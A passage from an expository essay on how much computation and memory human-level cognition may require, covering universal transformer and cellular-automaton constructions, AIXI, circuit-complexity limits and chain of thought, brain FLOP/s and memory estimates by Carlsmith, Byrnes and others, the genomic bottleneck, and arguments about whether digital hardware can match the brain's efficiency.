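Neural networks can play the same role. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer updates the numbers that represent a token, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt.

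The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes. The program's instructions move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current symbol is a 0 or a 1, or stop. The instructions and some punctuation need only 23 different tokens. As the transformer runs the program, it writes down each instruction it carries out. It has no separate tape, so it uses attention to work out the current symbol from this record. Writing out intermediate steps like this is called chain of thought.

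If an ordinary Turing machine needs t steps, the transformer needs at most on the order of t log t tokens. However, this estimate treats the length of the prompt as a constant. A jump takes one token for every instruction it passes over, so in a program with a million instructions a single jump could take almost a million tokens. The prompt would also have to be long enough to contain all the information the program needed, which is why the transformer itself can stay small.

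Qiu and colleagues simplify attention so that each token draws only on the best-matching earlier ones. Real transformers use softmax attention, which spreads some weight over all of them. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved that these networks can also compute whatever a Turing machine can, if they write out intermediate steps and can use the relative positions of tokens. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that a transformer whose weights take only three values can simulate a Turing machine that runs for at most t steps, with depth and width that grow in proportion to log t. Going from a million steps to a trillion would therefore only double the depth, though the number of written tokens would still grow in proportion to the number of steps.

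These proofs are about networks that mathematicians designed by hand, and none shows that training would produce such a network. In *Emergent Models*, Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues (2026) have tried to train very small systems of a related kind. Most of their models are cellular automata, rows or grids of cells in which one fixed rule updates every cell from its own value and its neighbours'. The user writes the input in some of the cells, applies the rule repeatedly until a stopping condition holds, then reads the output from the cells. The starting pattern in the other cells acts as the program.

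Bocchese and colleagues prove that, for some automata, changing only this starting pattern is enough to compute any computable function. They present the theorem as a restatement of the universal machine for machine learning, and acknowledge that universality does not make a system efficient or easy to train.

Their experiments use simpler automata that they have not shown to be universal. The main one has a 60-entry rule table and a ten-cell program. Each of these 70 parameters takes one of four values, so the model is 140 bits long. An evolutionary search kept a population of 40,000 candidates, trained them on whole numbers up to 30, and repeatedly changed and recombined the best. For five functions, including doubling a number and finding the remainder after division by four, the resulting automata gave the right answer for every number tested up to 1,000.

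The same method failed to learn multiplication. After 800 generations, the automata with 50-cell programs answered fewer than 20% of the training examples and fewer than 10% of the new ones correctly. Bocchese and colleagues could not isolate the cause, but they suspect the search was at fault. There are about a million possible ten-cell programs, but about 10³⁰ possible 50-cell programs. In related experiments with Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, random guessing worked almost as well as evolution. Small changes to a program did not seem to cause correspondingly small changes in its performance, so a partly successful program gave little guidance towards a better one.

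The successful automata also use a lot of space and time for what they do. They represent the number x by a mark x cells from a starting point, so 1,000 takes up a thousand cells instead of ten binary digits. A signal can move only one cell per step, so it needs at least a thousand steps to get from the program to the mark, and would need billions for a ten-digit decimal number.

### A short program that tries all the others

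A short program can also make up for its size by searching. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its observations and rules out those that contradict what it has observed. It gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. The definition fits on a few lines, but no computer can carry it out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an output.

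Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only agents whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. Of these, it keeps the ones it proves never overestimate their own future reward. Before each action, it runs the remaining agents and follows the one that predicts the highest reward. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the limits for which such a proof exists. If one of those agents performed at human level, AIXItl, which is itself a short program, could therefore match it.

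AIXItl needs roughly t × 2^l time for each action. If l is 1,000 bits, which is only enough for 125 characters of program text, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs. If l were 16 trillion bits, the size of the trillion-parameter model, the number of programs would have almost five trillion digits. AIXItl is compact only in description length, because it leaves the whole search for a good program until it has to act.

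### What a network can compute in one pass

Ordinary neural networks lie between these extremes. In its exact form, the 1989 theorem about networks with one hidden layer, known as the universal approximation theorem, is as follows. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded region K, and let ε be any error greater than zero. Then there is a network g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b), with some number k of hidden units, such that

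|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

This holds for any continuous σ that is not a polynomial.

The theorem does not limit k. A simple way to approximate a function is to divide the region into small cells and store a value for each. With 100 inputs and ten divisions per input, there are 10¹⁰⁰ cells. A network that worked like this would be little more than a look-up table that blended neighbouring entries, and under the theorem, the network could be this large. Landgrebe and Smith raise the question of training. The theorem also leaves open whether the network would work outside K. Bocchese and colleagues note that networks with the common ReLU function, σ(z) = max(z, 0), eventually follow straight lines as their input grows. Such a network cannot reproduce the remainder after division by four for all numbers, because that remainder keeps rising and falling.

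More layers can greatly reduce the number of units. Consider the function

T(x) = 2·max(x, 0) − 4·max(x − ½, 0)

for x between 0 and 1. It rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its graph has two straight pieces, and a network needs two ReLU units to compute it. Applying T to its own output doubles the number of pieces each time, and after k applications there are 2^k. A network with k layers of two units can compute the result. With only one hidden layer, m units give at most m + 1 straight pieces, so the network needs at least 2^k − 1 units. For k = 30, the deep network has 60 units and the shallow one has more than a billion. The deep network has to compute its 30 layers one after another, however, while the shallow one could compute all its units at once.

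A transformer has a fixed number of layers and produces each token in one pass through them. A longer prompt gets more computation in total, because the network works on all the tokens in parallel, but the longest chain of dependent steps does not grow. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that if the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, everything a transformer can compute in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, if their size grows only polynomially with the input's length and their gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on. The limit on precision matters because a number with unlimited digits could hold unlimited information, as in Siegelmann's networks.

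Even shallow circuits, such as those in TC⁰, can multiply and sort. They have difficulty with problems where each step seems to depend on the result of the one before.

### Composing permutations

Take five cups in a row, labelled ABCDE, and two kinds of move. A swap exchanges the first two cups, and a shift sends the first cup to the end. Starting from ABCDE, the moves swap, shift, swap, shift give

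ABCDE → BACDE → ACDEB → CADEB → ADEBC.

Someone who works step by step has to remember only the current order of the cups, which is one of 120 possible orders. Each move takes one simple operation, so n moves take n operations in sequence.

Workers can also combine the moves in parallel. A swap followed by a shift has the same effect as sending the second cup to the end. One worker can combine the first two moves into this single move while another combines the last two, and then either worker can combine the two results. Sending the second cup to the end twice turns ABCDE into ACDEB and then ADEBC, as before. Each round halves the number of moves, so n moves need about log₂ n rounds.

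If each of 1,000 moves can be any rearrangement of the five cups, the choice of method changes the cost as follows:

| Method | Stored entries | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Table of every possible sequence | about 10²⁰⁷⁹ | 1 |
| Combining moves in pairs | 14,400, with up to 500 copies in use at once | 10 |
| One move at a time | 14,400 | 999 |

The 14,400 entries give the result of combining any two of the 120 rearrangements. If a transformer combined one round of pairs per layer, ten layers would be enough for 1,000 moves but not for 2,000.

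There is good reason to doubt that a cleverer method could handle arbitrarily many moves with a fixed number of layers. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth proportional to log n. A transformer within Merrill and Sabharwal's limits could therefore compose any number of such permutations in one pass only if TC⁰ and NC¹ were the same class. Most complexity theorists think they differ, though nobody has proved it. Fixed-depth circuits can do the task with three or four cups, so this argument applies only to five or more.

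### Written steps, loops and missing knowledge

Chain of thought removes the limit by letting the transformer write down the new order of the cups after each move. That text becomes part of the input for its next pass. Each pass then needs to do only one small operation, so a fixed number of layers can handle a list of any length, provided the network has room for the text and enough precision to find its place in it. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers writing a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems Turing machines can solve in polynomial time.

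A network can also gain depth without adding parameters by looping, which means passing its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. With the pairwise method, ten loops would be enough for 1,000 moves and 20 for a million. Several very small networks that do well on puzzles use loops.

Both methods make a small network slower. At 20 tokens a second, writing a million tokens takes about 14 hours, which might be acceptable for a mathematical proof but not for a conversation. Faster hardware shortens each pass, but the passes must still run in order.

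Running a program for longer also cannot add information it lacks. A program of s bits that receives no input can produce only outputs whose shortest description is about s bits or less, however long it runs. A short program can print a million digits of π, because a simple rule determines them. If a telephone company assigns a million ten-digit numbers at random, a program that prints them in the order they were assigned has to store about 33 million bits.

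Much of what an adult knows is more like the list of telephone numbers than like π. Nobody can work out the French word for "owl", or the name of the woman next door, by thinking for longer. A small network can make up for its size by taking more steps when it plans, calculates or proves a theorem, but it has to store facts like these or look them up somewhere.

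## What does the human brain show about how much computation and memory is needed?

The human brain is a working example of a physical system capable of human cognition. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so a system of that size and power can do what people do by thinking, with whatever help it gets from a body, other people, and pencil and paper. This makes the brain a more useful guide to the size and speed of a program for human cognition than the physical thesis, which puts no useful limit on either.

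This existence proof covers only brain tissue. It does not show that silicon chips could do the same work within the same limits, because the chemistry of neurons may do that work far more efficiently than transistors can. It also does not show how large an artificial neural network would have to be, or that training could find such a network. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's design, and an adult brain has also had decades of experience.

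Researchers who use the brain to estimate how much computation and memory a network needs must convert cells and electrical pulses into FLOP/s and bits. They have tried several methods, and their estimates differ by many powers of ten.

### Counting the brain's operations

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report. The number that would be enough may be much larger than the minimum. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by counting the bricks in the only other bridge on the river. That many would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

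His main approach, the mechanistic method, adds up the work of the brain's parts. A neuron receives signals at synapses, its junctions with other neurons. Each signal raises or lowers the neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse called a spike to the synapses it forms on other cells. The basic estimate is therefore

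FLOP/s ≈ synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike.

Most estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates assumed averages that high, but firing uses a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fired just 1.8 times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Carlsmith therefore uses an average of 0.1 to 1 times a second.

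The cheapest way to model a spike's arrival is to add the synapse's strength to the neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOPs. That covers an estimate of 40 for the way a spike's effect builds up and fades over some 20 milliseconds, and leaves room for other complications. The two ends of the range are

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s and 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

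A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. The cost depends on how much detail the model includes:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
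| Izhikevich's two-equation model, updated every millisecond | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model of the currents through the cell's membrane, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary, so this part of the calculation also gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

He expects learning to fit within the same range. The usual way of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them, and simple rules for strengthening synapses take perhaps three to five FLOPs per change. He also expects the brain's other signals to add little computation. Many of its chemical messengers spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells at once. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

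The range could still be too low, because it counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. The range could also be much too high, because nobody knows which level of detail matters. Carlsmith illustrates this with a graphics chip that has 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s it actually performs.

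### Three other methods

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work machines can already do, and scales up the computation they need to the whole brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ calculations a second to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He multiplied this by about 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. In 2019 Eric Drexler compared systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight than the mechanistic ones. The retina may differ from the rest of the brain, and nobody knows exactly what the whole visual cortex does, so it is hard to tell whether a machine has matched it.

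The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper bound on its computation. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP requires erasing at least one bit, the brain does at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This assumption may be wrong, because some physical processes use little energy but take a lot of computation to simulate. Carlsmith still thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more than this limit. The brain probably does far less computation than its energy use would allow, because it uses much of that energy to move signals.

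The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* measures this in traversed edges per second, which is how quickly a computer can follow links through a large network. It estimates 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ for the brain, compared with 2.3 × 10¹³ for Sequoia, the best supercomputer on that benchmark at the time. If the brain had the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as the few computers AI Impacts examined, it would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The brain's ratio may be quite different, and Carlsmith had not checked the method in detail. The method's rough agreement with the mechanistic method is only weak confirmation, because both start from the number of synapses.

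Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at below 10%. These are one person's judgements, and the science is unsettled. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations, and lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

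### Does the detail inside a neuron matter?

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer model of one type of large cortical neuron. They then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the modelled cell would fire. Accurate predictions required a network of five to eight layers.

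Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at synapses whose response depends on local voltage, so nearby inputs can strengthen one another. With these receptors' effects removed from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith calculates from an earlier version of the study that a seven-layer network of this kind needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Using one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his main range.

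He gives several reasons not to rely on that figure. The researchers say that a smaller network might do as well. They also required their network to reproduce individual spikes and voltages very precisely, and the brain may not need such precision. In one large simulation of a brain, adding a single spike changed the whole pattern of firing within half a second. Real brains cope with noise that constantly shifts the timing of spikes, so their abilities probably do not depend on the exact timing of every spike.

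The difficulty of predicting a neuron also doesn't show how much useful computation it does. A hurricane can't run a supercomputer's programs, even though forecasting one takes a supercomputer. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this more directly by teaching a real neuron a task that the seven-layer network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimate. Paul Christiano, one of the people Carlsmith consulted, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do such a task.

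The shape of neurons is another reason to expect that less computation is needed. A neuron collects its inputs on branches called dendrites, and each branch can combine its own inputs before passing on the result. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinear step takes ten. A neuron without such branches needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs per update. If it has ten branches with 100 inputs each, they need 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOPs, and combining their results takes another 20, for a total of 1,120. The branches let the neuron compute more complicated functions for about 11% more computation. But the saving is much smaller when compared with a model that does almost nothing between spikes, because updating a hundred branches every millisecond could then multiply the computation by about a hundred.

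Some brain circuits also work well across a wide range of settings. In crabs and lobsters, a group of about 30 neurons produces the rhythms that move the stomach muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit and found that very different combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths produced almost the same rhythm. A model can therefore do the circuit's job without copying one exact set of values. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, points out that the biological details also help the circuit change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models cannot do.

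The 2021 study measured how much computation it takes to imitate a neuron closely. Nobody knows whether thinking depends on all the detail the network had to capture, so the resulting figure of about 10²¹ FLOP/s is more useful as a cautious upper estimate than as a minimum.

### How much does a person know?

Memory is estimated separately from FLOP/s, commonly by multiplying the number of synapses by the information each can hold. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, and estimated that a synapse could have any of 26 distinguishable strengths. Such a synapse would store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses would hold about 60 terabytes and 10¹⁵ would hold about 600. Other estimates of the information per synapse are as low as a quarter of a bit.

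This is the brain's capacity, but a person may have learned far less. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer worked out how many bits people must have retained to do as well as they did on tests of text they had read and pictures they had seen. He found that they retained only one or two bits per second of study. At that rate, a lifetime's learning comes to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

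Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimated that people act at about 10 bits a second, whatever the task. A fast typist, for example, manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at about one bit each. People in memory competitions take in information at similar rates. Someone who learned 10 bits every second, day and night, for a hundred years would accumulate

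10 × 3.15 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or about 4 gigabytes.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object in a reply, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025), that this rate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. While the typist chooses letters, her brain also adjusts many muscles to keep her upright and move her fingers accurately. The objection matters more for a robot than for a program that only has to think.

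A limit on behaviour also need not limit memory. A recording of every choice a person made in a century might fit into 4 gigabytes, but that person could also have answered countless questions that nobody asked. Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, and people may learn a good deal from this input without deliberately memorising it, such as how a friend walks or how water pours. Landauer's tests would not measure most of this knowledge. The low estimates are therefore most convincing for facts and other things people can report.

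### The case for one gaming computer

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) combines low estimates of computation and memory. He gives a 75% probability that a gaming computer with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card at the time, could run a program as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He assumes that researchers already know how to build such a program and have spent a few years making it efficient.

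For computation, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate. He uses the lower figure of 10¹⁴ synapses and allows one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He then argues that a program using the brain's methods would need far less computation than one simulating its neurons. Emulators of the Super Nintendo, a console that ran at about 3 megahertz, illustrate the difference. Programs that imitated it well enough to play its games ran on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s, but one meant to reproduce its behaviour exactly struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz machine. Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit, which is slightly more than the 8 × 10¹³ or so that the RTX 4090 can do.

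For memory, he guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the sort of knowledge found in a large language model, such as vocabulary, grammar and celebrity gossip. He compares this knowledge with such models and thinks it would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes.

That leaves about a thousand synapses per bit. Byrnes suggests that the brain needs so many because synapses both store information and compute with it. Many small patches of the visual cortex may each have to learn to detect edges, whereas an artificial network can store one edge detector and use it across the whole image. If a thousand different calculations need the same piece of knowledge, the brain may likewise need a thousand synapses to store it.

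In June 2024 Byrnes raised his memory limit to about 100 gigabytes, or roughly 10¹² bits. A reader had reminded him of people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The compressed text of that many books might take only about 3 gigabytes, but Peek may have remembered more than the words. Byrnes also conceded that he had confused useful knowledge with storage capacity. A learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many possible explanations, most of which turn out to be wrong.

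| Estimate | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, from memory tests | about 10⁹ | 125 megabytes |
| Zheng and Meister, 10 bits a second for a century | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 4 gigabytes |
| Byrnes, original upper limit | about 10¹¹ | 10 gigabytes |
| Byrnes, revised upper limit | about 10¹² | 100 gigabytes |
| Synapses at 4.7 bits each | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ | 60 to 600 terabytes |

Byrnes has not changed his original probability, but the revision weakens his case. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes would not fit. Experiments suggest that language models store roughly two to four bits of knowledge per parameter, so storing 10¹² bits would require a network of 250 to 500 billion parameters.

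According to Byrnes, the researcher Jacob Cannell objects that compressed knowledge takes extra computation to use, so a circuit that runs efficiently will not also be a compressed one. The brain may have so many synapses because they reduce the computation it needs. Cannell expects that training a human-level system would take about 1,000 graphics cards, mainly for their memory.

If compression is impossible, a program would have to store all 10¹⁴ synapses and read each one when a spike arrives, about once a second. At one byte per synapse, that means reading 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can read about 10¹² bytes a second from its memory, so the program would need about 100 cards to read the synapses fast enough, and about 4,000 to store them. At Byrnes's original figure of 10 gigabytes, one card could read all the program's data about 100 times a second.

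Byrnes replies that compression does not seem to add much to the computation language models need. He estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, needs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs to process a piece of text and learn from it. If this corresponds to a thought lasting 0.3 seconds in a tenth of the cortex, the brain uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOPs for the same step, ten times as many. Treating one pass through GPT-3 as a thought is little more than a guess, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt that the brain's extra synapses save it a great deal of computation.

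Byrnes thinks that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and use larger machines to compensate.

### The case for a quadrillion parameters

In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose building trained networks directly into glass or other materials. They use the same count of roughly 10¹⁴ synapses to argue that networks far larger than today's, which have about 10¹² parameters, may be useful. They consider it reasonable to hypothesise that human-level intelligence may require 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹, because the brain has so many synapses and its neurons behave in more complicated ways than artificial ones. At one byte each, 10¹⁸ parameters would fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes. They do not claim to know whether future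 AI will need such large models.

A total of 10¹⁵ parameters allows about ten per synapse, and 10¹⁸ allows 10,000. Beniaguev and his colleagues' seven-layer network has about nine million parameters, so a separate copy for each of 10¹¹ neurons would need about 10¹⁸ parameters. But neurons of the same type obey the same physics, so the copies could share most of their parameters and differ mainly in the strengths of their synapses. The complexity of neurons is therefore much stronger evidence for needing more computation than for needing more memory.

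A synapse also doesn't have to correspond to a parameter. An artificial network can use one parameter many times, as the shared edge detector does, and it can do a task by a method that suits its hardware. A honey bee has about a billion synapses, but Byrnes estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess better than any human. This shows that the number of synapses in a brain is a poor guide to how many parameters a particular ability requires. Because chess is a narrow task, it does not show that a network with fewer parameters than a bee has synapses could have general intelligence.

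The counting argument is more plausible for learning. People learn language from far less text than language models do, perhaps partly because they have so many synapses. If so, a network might need a very large number of parameters to learn as people do, even if a much smaller one could store what was learned.

### How much of the design is in the genome?

Specifying the brain's design takes much less information than listing its connections. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That information has to cover the whole body as well as the brain.

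In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared that figure with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. Identifying one of 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The genome cannot list the connections individually, so it must contain rules for growing them and for changing them with experience.

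The bottleneck does not affect every animal. The genome of *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between the worm's neurons, with almost all its space left over. The worm has about 7,000 connections among its 302 neurons. Naming the target of each takes just over eight bits, or about 58,000 bits in total, while its genome of 100 million base pairs can hold 200 million bits.

Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi, Alexei Koulakov and Zador tested the idea with artificial networks in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2024). They gave each unit in a large network a short binary label. A much smaller network, representing the genome, took the labels of two units and produced the strength of the connection between them. They trained the small network so that the large network it generated would do well at tasks such as recognising images. In several cases they could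 compress the large network by several orders of magnitude, and before any training of its own it still performed almost as well as a fully trained network. On harder problems, the compressed design also helped the network learn related tasks.

These experiments show that a short description can produce a large network with useful abilities from the start. They succeed because the connections that perform these tasks follow patterns that the small network can use. Arbitrary facts, such as randomly assigned telephone numbers, have no such patterns.

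The genome therefore limits the length of the brain's design, but not what the brain can learn. Let G be the length of the genome, E the length of a description of everything the person has experienced, and R the length of a description of the random events that affected the brain's growth. If K(B) is the length of the shortest description of the adult brain's learned state, then

K(B) ≤ G + E + R + c,

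where c covers the fertilised egg that reads the genome and the physical laws that govern its growth. The genome plays the part of the training script here, with experience as the data and chance events as the random numbers.

G is at most 6 billion bits, but E may be far larger. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of a billion bits a second, the senses take in about 4 × 10¹⁷ bits during 20 years of waking life, some 70 million times as much as the genome holds. Much of this is repetitive and the brain keeps only a small part of it, so the inequality is too loose to show how much an adult knows. Identical twins start with almost the same genome, but if one grows up in Lyon and the other in Osaka, each will know thousands of words that the other does not.

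## Can digital hardware do the brain's work within practical limits of energy and space?

The brain thinks and stores what a person has learned in little more than a litre of tissue, using about 20 watts. Machines can already match it on storage alone. Solidigm's 122-terabyte solid-state drive, on sale since 2025, could hold one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. It is smaller than a paperback and draws about 25 watts. But it reads roughly 7 gigabytes a second, so reading all those bytes once would take about four hours, whereas the average synapse may receive a spike as often as once a second.

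The hard part for digital hardware is using so much stored information quickly and with little energy. Some philosophers and engineers think this difficulty arises because digital programs do not depend on what the machine is made of, which is also what makes digital computers so useful.

### Medium independence in principle and in practice

The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term "medium independence" in 1985 to describe formal systems, which remain the same whatever physical form they take. In Morse code, for example, only the difference between a short and a long signal matters, so a flashing lamp, a whistle and pencil marks can all carry the same message. Piccinini contrasts this with a corkscrew, which can be made from many materials, but only ones rigid enough to pull out a cork. Computation makes no such physical demand. Since he holds that cognition is computation, he concludes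 that cognition is also medium independent. Functionalists, who think that something is a thought because of the role it plays and not because of its material, often rely on this idea.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, thinks this tells us little about what anyone could build. A large enough version of Charles Babbage's Victorian mechanical computer could run Microsoft Word in principle, but nobody could make one big and fast enough. She therefore calls a system's abilities *practically* medium independent only if some formal description of it meets two conditions:

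1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material, without relying on speculative technology.
2. The description accounts for everything that observers know the system can do.

Artificial neural networks that model parts of the brain meet condition 1 but not condition 2, because they represent electrical signals and leave out the chemistry. A description of every relevant molecule might meet condition 2, but it would probably take far too much computation to meet condition 1.

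### The argument from evolution's budget

Chirimuuta argues that no description of the brain is likely to meet both conditions:

1. Brains evolved under strict limits on energy and materials.
2. A signalling system is cheapest when it exploits as many of its material's own properties as it can.
3. People can transfer a system's abilities to a fundamentally different material only if most of those properties do not matter.
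4. The brain's abilities therefore probably depend on its material.
5. So human-like general intelligence on digital hardware is not feasible.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Signalling with a forearm illustrates premise 2. A digital code with two positions, up and down, sends one bit. If an observer can distinguish 32 angles, the same arm can send five bits, but the code then depends on how arms bend. Rahul Sarpeshkar showed in 1998 that analogue electronics, which use physical quantities in this way, can need far less energy and space than digital electronics. Digital circuits keep out noise better, so engineers accept the extra energy and space when they need precision.

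Premise 3 also reflects the energy a digital computer uses to stop its irrelevant physical properties from disturbing the relevant ones. For example, it runs fans to keep temperature from changing the results. There was no evolutionary pressure to keep the brain's signalling separate from the rest of its chemistry. Most signalling inside the brain uses local reactions that need little energy, and neurons reserve spikes, which need more, for messages that must travel far or arrive at a precise time.

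Zoe Drayson defends functionalism by distinguishing how a system computes from what it computes. On her view, the conductivity of neural tissue affects how the brain processes information, but the brain could still be implementing a formal system that other materials could also implement. Chirimuuta replies that brains, unlike computers, were not built to implement formal systems. She adds that even if a brain does implement one, someone still has to show that another material could run it within practical limits of energy and space.

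The weakest step is from premises 2 and 3 to premise 4, because a property can make a process more efficient without being necessary for the result. The inner ear separates the frequencies in speech with a flexible membrane and living hair cells. A cochlear implant does this with digital filters and at most about two dozen electrodes, and many users can hold a telephone conversation. Music often sounds poor to them, so the implant does not reproduce everything the ear does, but it reproduces a good deal of it with very different materials.

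Chirimuuta's conclusion applies only to human-like intelligence, by which she means a system that achieves the whole set of human capacities, including consciousness, by approximating the brain's own methods. She allows that digital networks may already have an "alien" kind of intelligence. She does not calculate how much energy a digital substitute would need, but suggests that someone should estimate the resources required to simulate the chemistry of a neural circuit. She also mentions a simplified model of the visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

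### Thagard's energy and Hinton's mortal computers

Thagard's argument from energy depends less on biology. Even if many materials could in principle perform the computation behind thinking, some may need too much energy to do it in practice. A functionalist can accept this and reply that it concerns how much energy thinking takes rather than what thinking is. A machine's energy supply is also not limited by what a primate can eat. If digital hardware needs a thousand times the brain's 20 watts, a data centre can easily supply the resulting 20 kilowatts.

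Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, made a related proposal in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Digital computers keep software separate from hardware, so a network's weights can outlive any machine that runs them. Hinton calls this immortality, and he suggests giving it up to save the energy needed to make every chip follow its instructions exactly. In an analogue circuit, voltages can represent the activity of units and conductances can represent weights. Each voltage drives a current through its conductance, which multiplies the activity by the weight, and the currents add up where the wires meet.

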